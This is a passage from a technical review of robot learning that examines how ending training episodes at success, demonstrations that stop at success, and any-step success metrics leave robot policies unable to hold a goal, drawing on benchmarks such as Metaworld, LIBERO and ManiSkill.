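Training can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. The robot agent in *CaPtain* first learned by imitating recorded episodes. In 240 test episodes after that stage, it declared success on an unfinished task 17 times and failed to declare it on a finished one 8 times. At a late stage of reinforcement learning, false declarations had fallen to 4 and missed declarations had risen to 21. The reward was −0.3 for a false declaration but 0.25 for completing a task without declaring success, so a missed declaration was the safer error. On an unfamiliar set of tasks, an even later version called its finish function in only 13 to 15 of 250 episodes, and often used its remaining requests to check a scene where it had already completed the task.

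Here the training episodes continued after success, for up to 15 requests, so missing experience is not the explanation. The reward also favored stopping, since it was 1 for a declared success and 0.25 for an undeclared one.

### What demonstrations leave out

Many recent robot policies learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. They can end up with much the same gap, even though they have no return for a termination mask to cut short.

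The usual method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. For a demonstration of T steps with the instruction ℓ, the training loss is

L = −[log π(a₀ | s₀, ℓ) + log π(a₁ | s₁, ℓ) + … + log π(a_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁, ℓ)]

where π(a | s, ℓ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If the recording stops as soon as the task is complete, the sum has no term for any later state. A policy that holds still after success and one that throws the object across the room have the same loss.

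The careful policy for the point mass makes a good demonstrator. It reaches x = 0 at step 4, and if the recording stops there, it contains the actions +1, +1, 0 and −1. The mass is still moving at speed 1, and no example shows what to do next. If the recording continues to step 10, it also contains another −1, which stops the mass, and five zeros, which keep it there. Cleaning the data by deleting every step in which the mass begins and ends at rest would remove those five zeros, which are the only examples of staying at the goal.

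*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training data for vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some pipelines also remove the steps in which the robot stands still. As a result, the training data contain no examples in which the correct action is to stay still.

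Jang and colleagues tested six such policies in a simulated kitchen by giving them an empty instruction. All six started moving in all 200 episodes. Five went on to complete an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not keep any of them still.

Jang and colleagues then trained one policy to stay still, with three training runs. For 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with empty, neutral or random text and set the correct action to no motion. In 1,800 test episodes with an empty or meaningless instruction, the resulting policies never completed a task and almost never touched anything, but their arms drifted slowly. The researchers counted an arm as still if the hand stayed within 5 cm of its starting point for 300 steps. The policy from one run stayed still in at least 87.5% of episodes for every kind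 of text, while the policy from another did so in only 1% to 57%, depending on the text.

The policies output small motions that added up. A hand that moves a sixth of a millimetre per step in one direction covers 5 cm in 300 steps, so a policy has to be very accurate to hold a position by itself. When a separate program sent a fixed command to stay still, the arm moved a few millimetres at most.

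This experiment tests whether a robot can wait before a task, which is not quite the same as staying in place after one. But it supports the idea that missing examples are part of the problem, because adding examples of stillness removed nearly all the unwanted contact. It also suggests such examples may not be enough for precise holding.

The gap is smaller if stopping is one of the recorded actions. After training by imitation alone, the *CaPtain* agent called its finish function in 125 of the 133 episodes in which it had completed the task. Many arm policies have no such action, and their training gives them no example of what to do after the point where the demonstrations end.

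### Starting the next task where the last one ended

A household robot rarely does one task in isolation. The Home Assistant Benchmark, a set of simulated housekeeping tasks, tests longer jobs made up of many short ones. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) describes the benchmark's SetTable task, in which the robot moves a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge to a dining table. For each object, the robot has to go to the drawer or fridge, open it, go to the object, pick it up, go to the table, put the object down, go back and close the drawer or fridge. Researchers commonly train the skills for these sixteen steps separately and run them in a fixed order.

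Karnik's 2023 MIT thesis, *Towards Stable Reinforcement Learning in Non-Episodic Tasks*, traces many of the failures of reinforcement learning policies on this benchmark to two problems. Objects did not stay securely where the robot placed them, and the planner ran open-loop, moving on to the next skill without checking and correcting the result of the last one. If a bowl slides off its target after the placing skill finishes, no later skill puts it back.

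Karnik considers two remedies. The first changes the steady-state condition for ending a training episode, so that the object must stay at the goal for a longer dwell time. The second leaves the learned policy unchanged but adds a corrective controller that takes over after the policy has run. The controller uses inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a chosen position. Adding the controller raised success on SetTable from 41.8% to 65.3%.

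In a chain this long, small improvements in each step greatly raise the overall success rate. If all sixteen steps were independent and equally reliable, an overall rate of 41.8% would mean about 94.7% per step, and 65.3% would mean about 97.4%. Real steps don't meet those assumptions, but the calculation shows how occasional unstable placements can make most attempts at a long task fail.

Karnik's results are consistent with termination having caused the unstable placements, but the improvement from the controller doesn't establish this. A controller that corrects the arm's position would help whether the policy had never learned to hold the goal or was just imprecise.

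The thesis also covers simulated walking robots that have to operate for longer than their training episodes. Karnik gave each policy the time remaining in the episode, and held that number constant in long tests so that the end never appeared to get closer. Across six tasks, there was only limited evidence that this helped. These episodes end after a fixed time rather than when the robot reaches a goal, so the results are more relevant to time limits than to success.

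Even when the first task's result stays in place, the arm may be in the wrong position for the second. Wang, Feng and colleagues studied this in *Causeway* (2026), using VLA policies trained by imitation and LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten tasks. After a policy completed one task, they changed the instruction to another without a reset. The policy could do the second task reliably from its standard starting position, but after the switch its success rate ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on which task came first. They call the states from which a familiar task has become inaccessible "task islands".

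The direction in which the gripper points accounts for much of the variation. Wang and colleagues compared its direction at the end of the first task with the direction from which demonstrations of the second task approach their object. The average difference ranged from 31° to 98° depending on the first task, and success was lower where the difference was larger (correlation −0.80). This is consistent with how little error the policies tolerated in separate tests, where success stayed near its usual level only if the gripper was within about 20° of a demonstrated direction and 30 mm of a demonstrated position. Success after one task was lower than the angle would predict because that task left the gripper inside a drawer.

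They tested whether this correlation was causal by moving the hand to a pose from the second task's demonstrations. Success returned to its usual level, provided that the first task had not changed the scene too much. Their proposed method does this without an external controller. It adjusts the network's activations so that the policy's own actions bring the hand back to such a pose, then lets the policy continue normally. The tests covered three VLA models and 71 pairs of tasks involving different objects, with the switch at three different moments. The method raised success from 3–26% to 47–65%, depending on the model.

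Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the robot's position causes these failures, but this does not show that the position is a problem because demonstrations end at success. If each demonstration had continued for a minute with the hand resting at the goal, the policy might have learned to stay there, but its gripper would be just as badly placed for the next task. Demonstrations that went on to withdraw the arm to a neutral pose would help more. So would demonstrations that begin where other tasks end, and their endings would not need to change. Training without resets exposes an agent to more varied starting states, which might help for the same reason.

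An arm can also continue its old task after the instruction changes. Wang and colleagues gave policies two different instructions in the same state and measured how much the resulting actions differed. As the hand approached an object, the difference shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its initial size. Close to contact, then, the policies were acting mostly on camera and joint-sensor data, and a new instruction had little effect.

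*APT* (2026), a paper on following instructions, tested π0.5, one of the models that Wang and colleagues used, on chains of tasks. The model failed all 20 trials. The paper attributes every failure to language and none to physical execution: in 12 trials the robot did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it got the target wrong. The arm's position may still have mattered, because a policy stuck on a task island could also look as if it is ignoring its instructions. A count of visible errors cannot separate the two explanations, but moving the arm to a familiar pose before each new instruction would.

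### How one could show that termination is the cause

A direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in whether success ends the episode, then let both run past the goal. Few published experiments do this. Some studies of termination rules, for a simulated reaching arm and for robot hands that turn objects, address the question. The closest comparisons in other work differ from this test in some important way.

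*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a similar method to study a different kind of ending, in which a human expert watches a robot and stops the episode if the robot does something wrong. The robot is meant to learn from these interventions. The paper compares treating the stop as termination with treating it as truncation. In one test, the extra reward meant to discourage interventions was zero throughout, so only termination could discourage them. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, but at the expense of its original behaviour, and its success rate collapsed.

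This is strong evidence that a termination rule can change behaviour by itself, apart from the reward. But the agent there was supposed to avoid the ending, and termination made it do so too strongly. The result doesn't show how well an agent maintains a goal state if its training episodes ended on arrival.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) compares episodic soft actor-critic with a version for continuing tasks. The continuing version performed as well or better, but needed simple changes to the reward functions. An experiment that changes the reward and the termination together can show that continuing training works, but not how much of a later failure to hold a goal comes from termination alone.

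A thorough test would need four agents instead of two, because ending an episode at success removes later rewards from the objective and later steps from the training data. One agent would lose both, one only the rewards, one only the data, and one neither. If all four held the goal equally well, any failures to hold it would have to come from something else, such as imprecise control. A programmer can set the mask that removes the rewards and the reset that removes the data separately in any simulator.

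Long unattended runs on real robots could at least show how common these failures are, but few accounts of such runs published in 2025 and 2026 track what happens to each goal after the robot reaches it. Nearly all the figures above come from simulation. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their work on a real arm, and one instruction in *CaPtain*'s hardware tests was to pick up a green cube for 10 seconds. A trial that short would miss the slow drift that Jang and colleagues measured, where each step looks like standing still.

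## Do standard evaluations notice a goal that is reached and then lost?

A longer trial would reveal slow drift only if the evaluation scored the end of the trial. Many standard evaluations stop a trial at the first step on which the success predicate is true. Others let the robot continue but report only whether it succeeded at some point. Either way, a policy that holds the goal can get the same score as one that passes through it.

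### Four ways to score one trial

Suppose a trial lasts T steps, and let gₜ be 1 if the success predicate is true after step t and 0 if it is false. An evaluator could then use any of these measures:

- **Success at any step** is 1 if gₜ = 1 for at least one t.
- **Success at the final step** is g_T.
- **Share of steps at the goal** is (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)/T.
- **Success over a closing hold window** is 1 only if g = 1 on every one of the last w steps.

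A trial that passes the closing-window test also succeeds at the final step, and a trial that succeeds at the final step has succeeded in at least one step. Over the same trials, the closing-window success rate therefore can't exceed the final-step rate, which can't exceed the any-step rate.

The point mass shows how much the measures can differ. In a 12-step trial, the careful policy reaches the goal at step 4 and stays there. The fast policy reaches it at step 3, then either brakes, returns to the goal at step 9 and stays, or keeps speeding up and finishes 72 units past it.

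| Policy | Any step | Final step | Steps at the goal | Last 3 steps | Last 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, then returning | 1 | 1 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 1 | 0 |
| Fast, then leaving | 1 | 0 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 | 0 |

A metric that counts success at any step gives all three policies a perfect score. If the evaluator broke the tie by time to first success, both fast policies would rank above the careful one.

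The any-step score also depends heavily on the length of the trial. If a policy had an independent 0.5% chance of meeting the condition on each step, it would meet it at least once in 92% of 500-step trials, but at the final step in only 0.5%. Real steps are far from independent, but giving the same policy more time can raise its any-step score and cannot lower it.

Measuring success at the final step detects the policy that leaves, but the result depends on the trial's length. The returning policy would fail an 8-step trial and pass a 9-step one. A policy could also arrive like the careful one and then swing gently back and forth, crossing the goal at steps 4, 7, 10 and 13. It would pass a trial of 10 or 13 steps and fail one of 11 or 12. It would always fail a test that required it to be at the goal for the last two steps.

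The share of steps spent at the goal falls both when a robot arrives late and when it fails to stay. A policy that waits for two steps, moves at speed 1 and then stops at the goal spends 5 of 12 steps there, the same as the fast policy that overshoots and returns. Counting only from the first arrival gives 100% for the policy that stops and 50% for the one that overshoots. That measure is undefined for a trial in which the robot never arrives, so an evaluator would have to report it alongside the any-step rate.

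The gap also appears in experiments. In one of the peg-insertion runs by Qin and colleagues, the four policies that took turns would score 46.5% if success counted at any step, but 1.5% if it counted only at the final step.

An evaluator who runs every trial to its time limit and records the predicate at each step can calculate all four measures afterwards. Stopping trials at the first success leaves enough data for only the any-step score.

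### What common benchmarks count

Metaworld is a suite of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Metaworld's *Evaluation* counts an agent as successful if the success flag is 1 at any point in the episode, "not just at the end". The sample code stops the episode at the first success. The ready-made scoring functions are also written for environments with a wrapper that ends the episode automatically on success, so they don't record what the arm would have done next.

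LIBERO, the family of benchmarks that includes the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, works in much the same way. Its success condition is a conjunction of simple predicates (*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, 2026), such as a bowl resting on a plate or a drawer being closed. According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the simulator checks the condition after every control step and ends the episode as soon as it is true, even if the policy has already chosen further actions.

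The conjunction catches some lost goals. *WorldFailBench* (2026) notes that all the predicates must hold simultaneously. In one task, the robot has to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. If the soup falls out before the sauce goes in, the robot has not succeeded, even though it put each can in the basket at some point. In temporal logic, the test is F(a ∧ b), which is stricter than F a ∧ F b. But the last part to become true has to hold for only one step.

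In *WorldFailBench*, the simulator runs for ten steps (half a second at 20 steps per second) before the policy starts to act, so that objects can settle. There is no similar pause after success, when an object that the robot has just put down might also need time to settle.

OmniGibson, the simulator behind the BEHAVIOR benchmark of household activities, has a success condition for reaching tasks called *reaching_goal*. It ends the episode as soon as the robot's hand is within a set distance of the goal, half a metre by default. The hand can be moving at any speed and doesn't have to stay there. A programmer who uses this condition unchanged in both training and testing therefore never sees what happens after the hand arrives.

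ManiSkill, another widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, makes a lost goal easier to detect. Its recommended evaluation ignores terminations, runs each episode to the end, and records both `success_once` and `success_at_end`. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the fraction of episodes in which the robot reached the goal but had lost it by the end.

For learning from demonstrations, ManiSkill's *Setup* guide describes `success_once` as generally "the only metric that matters" and the one that research typically reports. The guide gives no reason, but one possibility is that demonstrations often end at success, so a final-step score would test behaviour the policy was never shown. `success_once` would then be a fair measure of imitation, but it isn't evidence that the robot can be left running.

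ManiSkill's *Setup* guide for reinforcement learning lists both `success_once` and `success_at_end` without preferring either. Its general example for running many simulations in parallel leaves terminations on, while its evaluation code turns them off. An engineer who trains with the first and tests with the second would test the policy in states after success that were absent from training. The resulting drop from `success_once` to `success_at_end` would be useful to know.

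### Transient successes in published results

Some researchers state explicitly that a momentary success counts. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch using only a model that watches video and estimates progress towards a goal. The robots succeeded in at least 50% of trials on 24 of 40 tasks. A trial counted as a success if the success condition held at any step, so briefly lifting an object was enough. Schroeder and colleagues describe this criterion as consistent with earlier work on robots that learn manipulation by practising.

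This is the right test for some of their tasks. One real robot had to touch a toy-sized strawberry among other objects, and a touch is complete the moment it happens. Another had to pick up a can, and passed if it visibly lifted the can off the table at any point, even if it dropped it a second later. Most people who ask a robot to pick up a can would not be satisfied with that.

The training reward was stricter than the evaluation score, which counted success at any step. The video model estimated progress at every step, and its training data included clips played backwards, labelled as lost progress. A robot that dropped the can should therefore have received less reward on the following steps. The policies may have learned to hold objects better than the any-step score can show. Schroeder and colleagues ran each evaluation episode for a fixed number of steps, so in simulation they could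 have reported success at the final step with almost no extra effort.

*PERMVLA* (Chen, Rui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training VLA models, gives a more detailed example. The usual method trains a policy to predict a short sequence of actions in order. The researchers also trained it to predict the same actions in shuffled orders. For one task, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, they let three policies run for the full 520 steps instead of stopping at the first success.

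| Training method | First success | Times the goal was then lost | Goal true at step 520 | Pot's tilt at step 520 | Gripper touching pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | Step 240 | 4 | Yes | 90° | No |
| Usual order, two passes | Never | – | No | 58° | No |
| Usual and shuffled orders | Step 265 | 0 | Yes | 30° | Yes |

The first policy lost the goal four times but still passes at the final step because it happened to have regained the goal by then. It also left the pot lying on its side. The predicate requires only that the stove is on, the pot touches the stove, and the pot's reference point is inside a region above the burner. It does not check whether the pot is upright or the gripper has released it.

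A hold window would not fix that second problem, because a pot lying still on its side would pass a window of any length. Requiring a condition to hold is useful only if the condition describes what people want. The better policy also failed to achieve that here, since it left the pot tilted and still touching the gripper.

The comparison covers only one run per policy in a single scene. Chen, Rui and colleagues picked the scene because the third policy had succeeded there in earlier runs and the other two had failed, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate how common such losses are. The first policy's success in the new run also shows how much results can vary from one trial to the next. Still, the comparison shows that a policy can pass both the any-step and final-step tests without keeping the pot where it belongs.

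Chen, Rui and colleagues also examined the 41 demonstrations of this task in the training data. Three ended with the gripper still commanded to close. The other 38 ended with commands to open it, lasting a median of nine steps. They suggest that such abrupt endings may teach policies to finish badly, though they did not test this by changing the demonstrations.

### When first success is a fair measure

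For many tasks, stopping at the first success doesn't change the result, because the goal stays met without further action. Chen, Rui and colleagues ran two other tasks to the time limit of 520 steps. One policy had put a bowl in a drawer and closed the drawer by step 386, and the goal stayed met to the end. In the other task, two policies put both shopping items in a basket, finishing at steps 230 and 338 respectively, and the items were still there at the end. Stopping at success would have saved between a quarter and just over half of the simulation time in these three runs, with the same result.

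However, whether a goal persists can depend on what happens after the predicate becomes true. The pot can satisfy the placement test while the gripper is still holding it, so an episode that stops there ends before the robot lets go. The evaluator then assumes, without having seen it, that the pot will stay in place once released. Even when a goal would persist on its own, the evaluator assumes that the policy will not undo it.

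Another argument for counting first success is that a supervisor can stop the robot. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*. A language model chooses from a library of trained skills, and a separate program, the executor, runs each skill and checks after every step whether to stop it. The executor also interrupts the skill as soon as the overall goal is met. If a robot will always have this kind of supervisor, its policy does not need to handle what happens after success.

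They found that requiring a skill to hold its result can even be misleading in such a system. Before using the library, they tested each skill from the starting states in the demonstrations. They ran it for 1.5 times the length of the demonstrated segment and scored only the final state, so a skill that met its condition and then lost it failed. In a task of uncovering and inserting a peg, the test results led the language model to avoid a skill that would have been useful if stopped in time. The system succeeded in 1 of 8 trials with the tests and in all 8 without them.

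The scoring rule may not be the whole explanation. The peg started in unfamiliar positions in the 8 trials but not in the tests, and the version with tests had an extra policy for each skill. On the other four tasks, the version with tests succeeded in 19 of 32 trials overall, against 13 for the other version. But the peg task illustrates why an evaluation should match how the skill will be used. If another program would stop the policy, this can mean not penalising the policy for what it does after that point.

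The supervisor in these experiments read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, an advantage that a real one would lack. A supervisor that has to judge success from camera images can be wrong or late. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 trials by hand and sorted the errors made by their own video model and three others. For their model, the largest category, at 34%, was missing a brief contact or change of state. For GPT-5, the largest, at 42%, was detecting a success that had not happened.

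The detector's speed also matters. Their model took about a second to judge each video frame, and GPT-5 took about nine. They were labelling recorded episodes, where delay does little harm. But during live control at 20 steps per second, a one-second judgment takes 20 steps, and the fast point mass is at its goal for only one step. A supervisor could use a much faster detector.

Stopping the policy also doesn't necessarily stop the robot. A moving arm has to slow down, and an arm holding a cup has to keep its grip. A supervisor therefore needs a controller that can take over, such as the fixed command that kept the arm still for Jang and colleagues. If the deployed robot will have both, the evaluator can include them in the test and keep the trial running after the controller takes over.

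Some of the goals that Jiang and colleagues set explicitly require holding an object, such as retrieving the peg and holding it, or pouring while holding the container. They credited success at the first step where the goal was true, and the executor stopped there. The system scored 92.5% on the group of tests that included these goals, but that score does not measure how long the robot would have kept hold of the peg.

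A more practical reason to keep the standard rule is comparability. If earlier papers counted success at any step, a new paper that counts success only at the final step will look worse even if its method is just as good. Chen, Rui and colleagues kept the standard rule for their main results even though they had shown its weakness. Comparability is a good reason to keep reporting the old number, but evaluators can report the new one as well. If they run trials to the end, they can calculate both from the same data, and the only extra work is running the additional steps.

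Results that use the same success rule aren't comparable if the time limits differ. On LIBERO's set of ten long tasks, *WorldFailBench* allows 520 policy actions, whereas *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* allows 4,000 simulator steps. These limits may suit the very different systems in the two papers, but a policy with more time has more chances to reach the goal once. A success rule based on a closing window would be less affected by the extra time, since the robot has to be at the goal when time runs out.

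### Tests that require holding

An evaluation can require a dwell time and still end episodes early. Jiang and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with adapted Metaworld tasks. For the drawer and the door, they counted a success and ended the episode once the opening had stayed within the accepted range for three consecutive control steps. At 80 steps per second, that is less than a twentieth of a second. The rule excludes openings that are in range for only a single step, but a drawer that is still sliding could meet it.

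A robot can satisfy a dwell time early in a trial and lose the goal later, and nobody will notice the loss if the episode ends at the success. A closing window instead requires the goal to be true at the end, so a robot that loses it halfway through has to get it back and keep it.

Evaluators could also inspect the termination rule before training a policy. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to write whole training set-ups for simulated robots, including the rewards and termination rules. They scored whether the design was sound, whether the code ran and whether the trained policy met a criterion for the task. Code often ran without producing a successful policy. On an object-lifting task, code written by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in 90% of trials, but none of the policies succeeded. With their own system, the code also ran in 90%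 of trials, and 40% produced a successful policy.

A researcher judged the designs against a written checklist, without knowing which system had produced each one. For a walking humanoid, the design needed a time limit of 16 to 20 seconds and a height below which the robot counted as having fallen. It also had to distinguish a fall from a recoverable stumble, which should not end the episode. For tasks with a goal state, a similar checklist could cover whether the episode ends when the goal is reached and, if so, what keeps the goal true afterwards. That would flag a risk, but it would not show whether a particular policy holds the goal.

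How long a closing window should be depends on how the robot might fail. A hand drifting as slowly as those in Jang and colleagues' stillness tests would pass a three-step window almost anywhere, but fail a 300-step window with a tolerance of a few centimetres. For a gripper that should hold a cup until somebody takes it, the window should be as long as the gripper might have to wait.

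## Can a termination rule teach an agent to stay at the goal?

A test with a closing window can show that a policy leaves its goal after reaching it, but the policy still has to learn to stay. One way to teach this is to continue training episodes after arrival and reward every step at the goal. In the closest published comparison, simulated arms trained this way spent less time on target than arms whose episodes ended at the target. Those episodes ended only once the arm had almost stopped, which probably explains much of the difference.

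### Five rules for what happens on arrival

Designers have several options between ending an episode at first contact and letting it run on.

| Rule | When the goal condition becomes true | What the agent gains by holding |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate on arrival | The episode ends | Nothing |
| Terminate at near-zero velocity | The episode ends only if the robot has almost stopped | Nothing after the end, but it has to brake first |
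| Require a dwell time | A counter starts, and success comes after a set number of steps in a row | The success itself, then nothing |
| Run a fixed horizon | The episode continues to a set step | Reward on every remaining step |
| Set a new goal without a reset | The target changes and the robot carries on from where it is | Nothing directly, but a clumsy arrival makes the next goal harder |

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) still ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal. Its simulated arm has to reach a point among pillars without hitting them. On every step, the arm loses reward in proportion to its distance from that point. When it arrives, the episode ends and it gets a one-time bonus, which requires only that its hand be within 3 cm of the point. This is sensible for a study of obstacle avoidance, but the bonus gives the arm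 no reason to slow down.

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a similar problem and names the two main options "reach-and-terminate" and "reach-and-stay". It trains its arm with reach-and-stay. Episodes last 125 steps and the arm typically reaches the target after 20 to 50, which leaves 75 to 105 steps to practice staying there. One of the rewards subtracts the distance to the target from twice the arm's maximum reach, so it is almost always positive. Under reach-and-stay, the arm keeps receiving that reward at the target, so it has no incentive to hover outside as the docking spacecraft did.

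A definition of success can also include staying at the goal. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) counts a task as solved when the system reaches a set of goal states and stays there. This is the right standard for an arm that has to keep its position, but it doesn't specify which training rule would teach the arm to meet it.

### Ending at rest against paying for staying

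In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of training Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a plane. The arm must quickly bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target and keep it there. The policy observes the fingertip's position and velocity and the direction to the target, and outputs a torque for each joint.

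| Formulation | Reward on each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | 1 inside the target, minus the distance to it outside | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | 1 inside the target, 0 outside | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target with near-zero velocity |

The first two reward the arm for staying. Vasan and colleagues set the guiding reward's limit at 1,000 steps so that episodes would be long enough to encourage this. In the minimum-time version, a timeout does not end the episode. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays in place, and the penalties keep adding up, with an extra penalty for the time a reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per reset, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps scores −385.

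They trained 30 agents with each formulation on an easy and a hard version of the task, which differed in target size. All agents used soft actor-critic with the same settings. The guiding reward produced the fastest learning, so it would have been the choice based on learning curves. The minimum-time agents learned most slowly, and their progress varied most from run to run.

Tests of the finished policies reversed the ranking. Vasan and colleagues ran them in 5,000-step episodes and measured how long each took to reach the target and how long it then stayed there. The minimum-time policies arrived about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed on the target longer, earning over 500 more reward per episode at 1 per step. When scored with the guiding reward, they did about as well on the easy version as the agents trained on that reward,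 and better on the hard one.

This is evidence against the simple claim that an agent cannot learn to stay at a goal if its episodes end there. The minimum-time agents received no reward for staying, and their episodes ended as soon as the arm came to rest on the target. The other agents received a reward of 1 for every step on the target and had most of each episode to practise staying there. If termination alone prevented agents from learning to stay, the minimum-time arms should have drifted away first.

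Under both rewards for staying at the target, the best policy is to go there and stay, but the agents did not learn that policy well enough. When Vasan and colleagues tested them on the minimum-time task, the agents struggled to get their speed close to zero at the target. One possible reason is that the reward inside the target doesn't depend on speed, so a fingertip moving around inside earns as much as one at rest until it leaves.

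The experiment does not show why the minimum-time rule worked, but the velocity condition could help in two ways. First, it changes the objective, because an arm that arrives too fast has to brake and come back before the penalties stop, as the point mass does under the same rule. Second, it changes the training data. A fast arrival doesn't end the episode, so the data include many steps that begin inside the target, and in most of them the arm should slow down. A network that has learned to brake against slow movement in any direction will probably output values close to zero when the arm is still, so holding still takes only a small extrapolation from training.

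This comparison shows little about termination without the velocity condition, because Vasan and colleagues did not simulate a version that ended the episode on contact at any speed. The reward, the ending and the episode length also changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Some of the extra time on target may come from arriving sooner, which leaves more of the 5,000 steps to stay there.

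The task itself may also make staying at the goal easy, since a planar arm may need little effort to stay still once it has stopped. For a balanced pole or a raised arm, near-zero velocity is much weaker evidence that the robot can stay where it is. An arm swinging upwards against gravity stops for an instant at the top of its swing, so if the target were there, the arm would pass a velocity test just before falling back.

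Tests on two real arms partly fill the gap. The UR5, an industrial arm, had to bring its fingertip to a red target on a screen, and its episodes ended when the target covered more than 1.5% of the camera image. The Franka arm had to bring its wrist camera close to a bean bag, and its episodes ended when the bag covered more than 12%. Vasan and colleagues mention no speed condition for either arm. For each arm, they trained separate policies with a minimum-time rule and a guiding reward, then tested them in episodes of 500 and 1,000 steps. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and again stayed on target longer.

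Some evidence suggests that ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal, whatever its speed, can still teach it to stay there, but the goals in these tasks are easy to hold. Moving the camera even closer makes the target larger in the image, so an arm that overshoots the threshold can still be on target. The Franka policy also commands joint velocities rather than torques, so to stay still it only has to output zeros, and the robot's own controller holds the arm in place.

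### The price of a stricter ending

A stricter success condition is harder to meet by accident, which matters if the reward is −1 everywhere and the agent can learn only by stumbling on the goal. Vasan and colleagues found that learning depended heavily on how often an untrained, random policy reached the goal, and they judged ten hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. On the Franka task, random movement produced about 13 hits when the arm was reset every 3 or 6 seconds, but only about 8 when it was reset every 30 seconds, perhaps because an arm in an unhelpful position stays there longer.

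A designer can tune the time limit without changing the task, because a minimum-time episode doesn't end until the arm succeeds. The designer can also start with a loose success condition and tighten it as the agent improves, as Vasan and colleagues demonstrated on both arms.

The designer also has to decide how slowly the arm must be moving for the episode to end. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) adapts Reacher to end when the fingertip is within 0.05 of the target and the combined angular velocity of the two joints is at most 2. The paper is about correcting the learning formulas for episodes of varying length, not about holding the fingertip at the target. If the units are metres and radians per second, an outstretched 20 cm arm turning at the shoulder could meet this condition with its fingertip moving at 40 cm per second, fast enough to cross the whole target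 zone in a quarter of a second. The velocity limit would then rule out little more than the fastest arrivals.

### Robot hands that count goals in passing

Turning an object in a robot hand is a harder case than Reacher, because the object moves separately from the fingers and can fall. It is also the task for which researchers have thought most about what should happen when the agent succeeds.

In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn a cube to requested orientations. When the cube came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the program set a new target and the hand carried on without a reset. The score was the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used the same scheme with a cheaper four-fingered hand and no limit on the score. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube or the cube stayed stuck for more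 than 80 seconds. The best trial reached 112 targets.

Setting a new goal after each success fixes part of the problem with termination. Later targets still count, so if the hand reaches one target in a way that makes it drop the cube, the agent loses all the rewards that would have followed. The data also contain many steps that begin where the agent has just succeeded, but by then the target has moved, so the agent practises leaving each goal in a controlled way but never staying there. This is much like training with Toussaint and Hönig's tunnel goals, except that here the agent continues from wherever it is.

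Handa and colleagues also tested how well the hand could hold the cube at the target. They changed the target only after the cube had stayed within 0.4 radians of it for a set number of consecutive frames, and any lapse reset the count. In simulation, the average number of consecutive successes fell as the required hold got longer.

| Frames the cube had to stay near the target | Average consecutive successes in simulation |
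|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 27.3 |

On the real hand, a 10-frame hold gave averages of 16.6 to 21.0 in three sets of trials on different days. Without the hold, the averages were 20.8 to 27.8.

These are decent results for a policy that had no training in holding. Still, if one frame is one control step, 20 frames last only two thirds of a second. The test's tolerance of 0.4 radians was also wider than in training, where the target changed only when the cube was within 0.1 radians. A hand still turning the cube from 0.4 towards 0.1 radians would meet the wider tolerance for several frames. Handa and colleagues intended the test to check their estimates of the cube's orientation, because noise can register a success when the cube overshoots the target. They note that keeping the cube fully stationary would require a different reward.

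Counting goals remains a common measure. In *PTLD*, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026) added touch sensors to a similar hand and scored it by how long it held the object before dropping it and how many orientations it reached. The average number of orientations across ten trials rose from 2.1 to 3.3. Both scores are useful measures of dexterity, but a hand could do well on both without ever holding an object still at the requested angle.

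### Teaching a hand to stop

In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) wanted the object to stop at the target pose. They argue that a robot using a tool has to turn it to the right pose and then hold it there. They point out that OpenAI never trained its controller to do this, and they found stopping at a target harder to learn than passing through it. They used a downward-facing robot hand and a single depth camera to observe the object.

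Chen, Tippur and colleagues at first ended each training episode as soon as the object's orientation was close enough to the target. In simulation, the controller still steadied the object near the target. On the real hand, the same controller often overshot, and the object swung back and forth around the target. The researchers attribute this to delays, sensor noise and differences between simulated and real physics.

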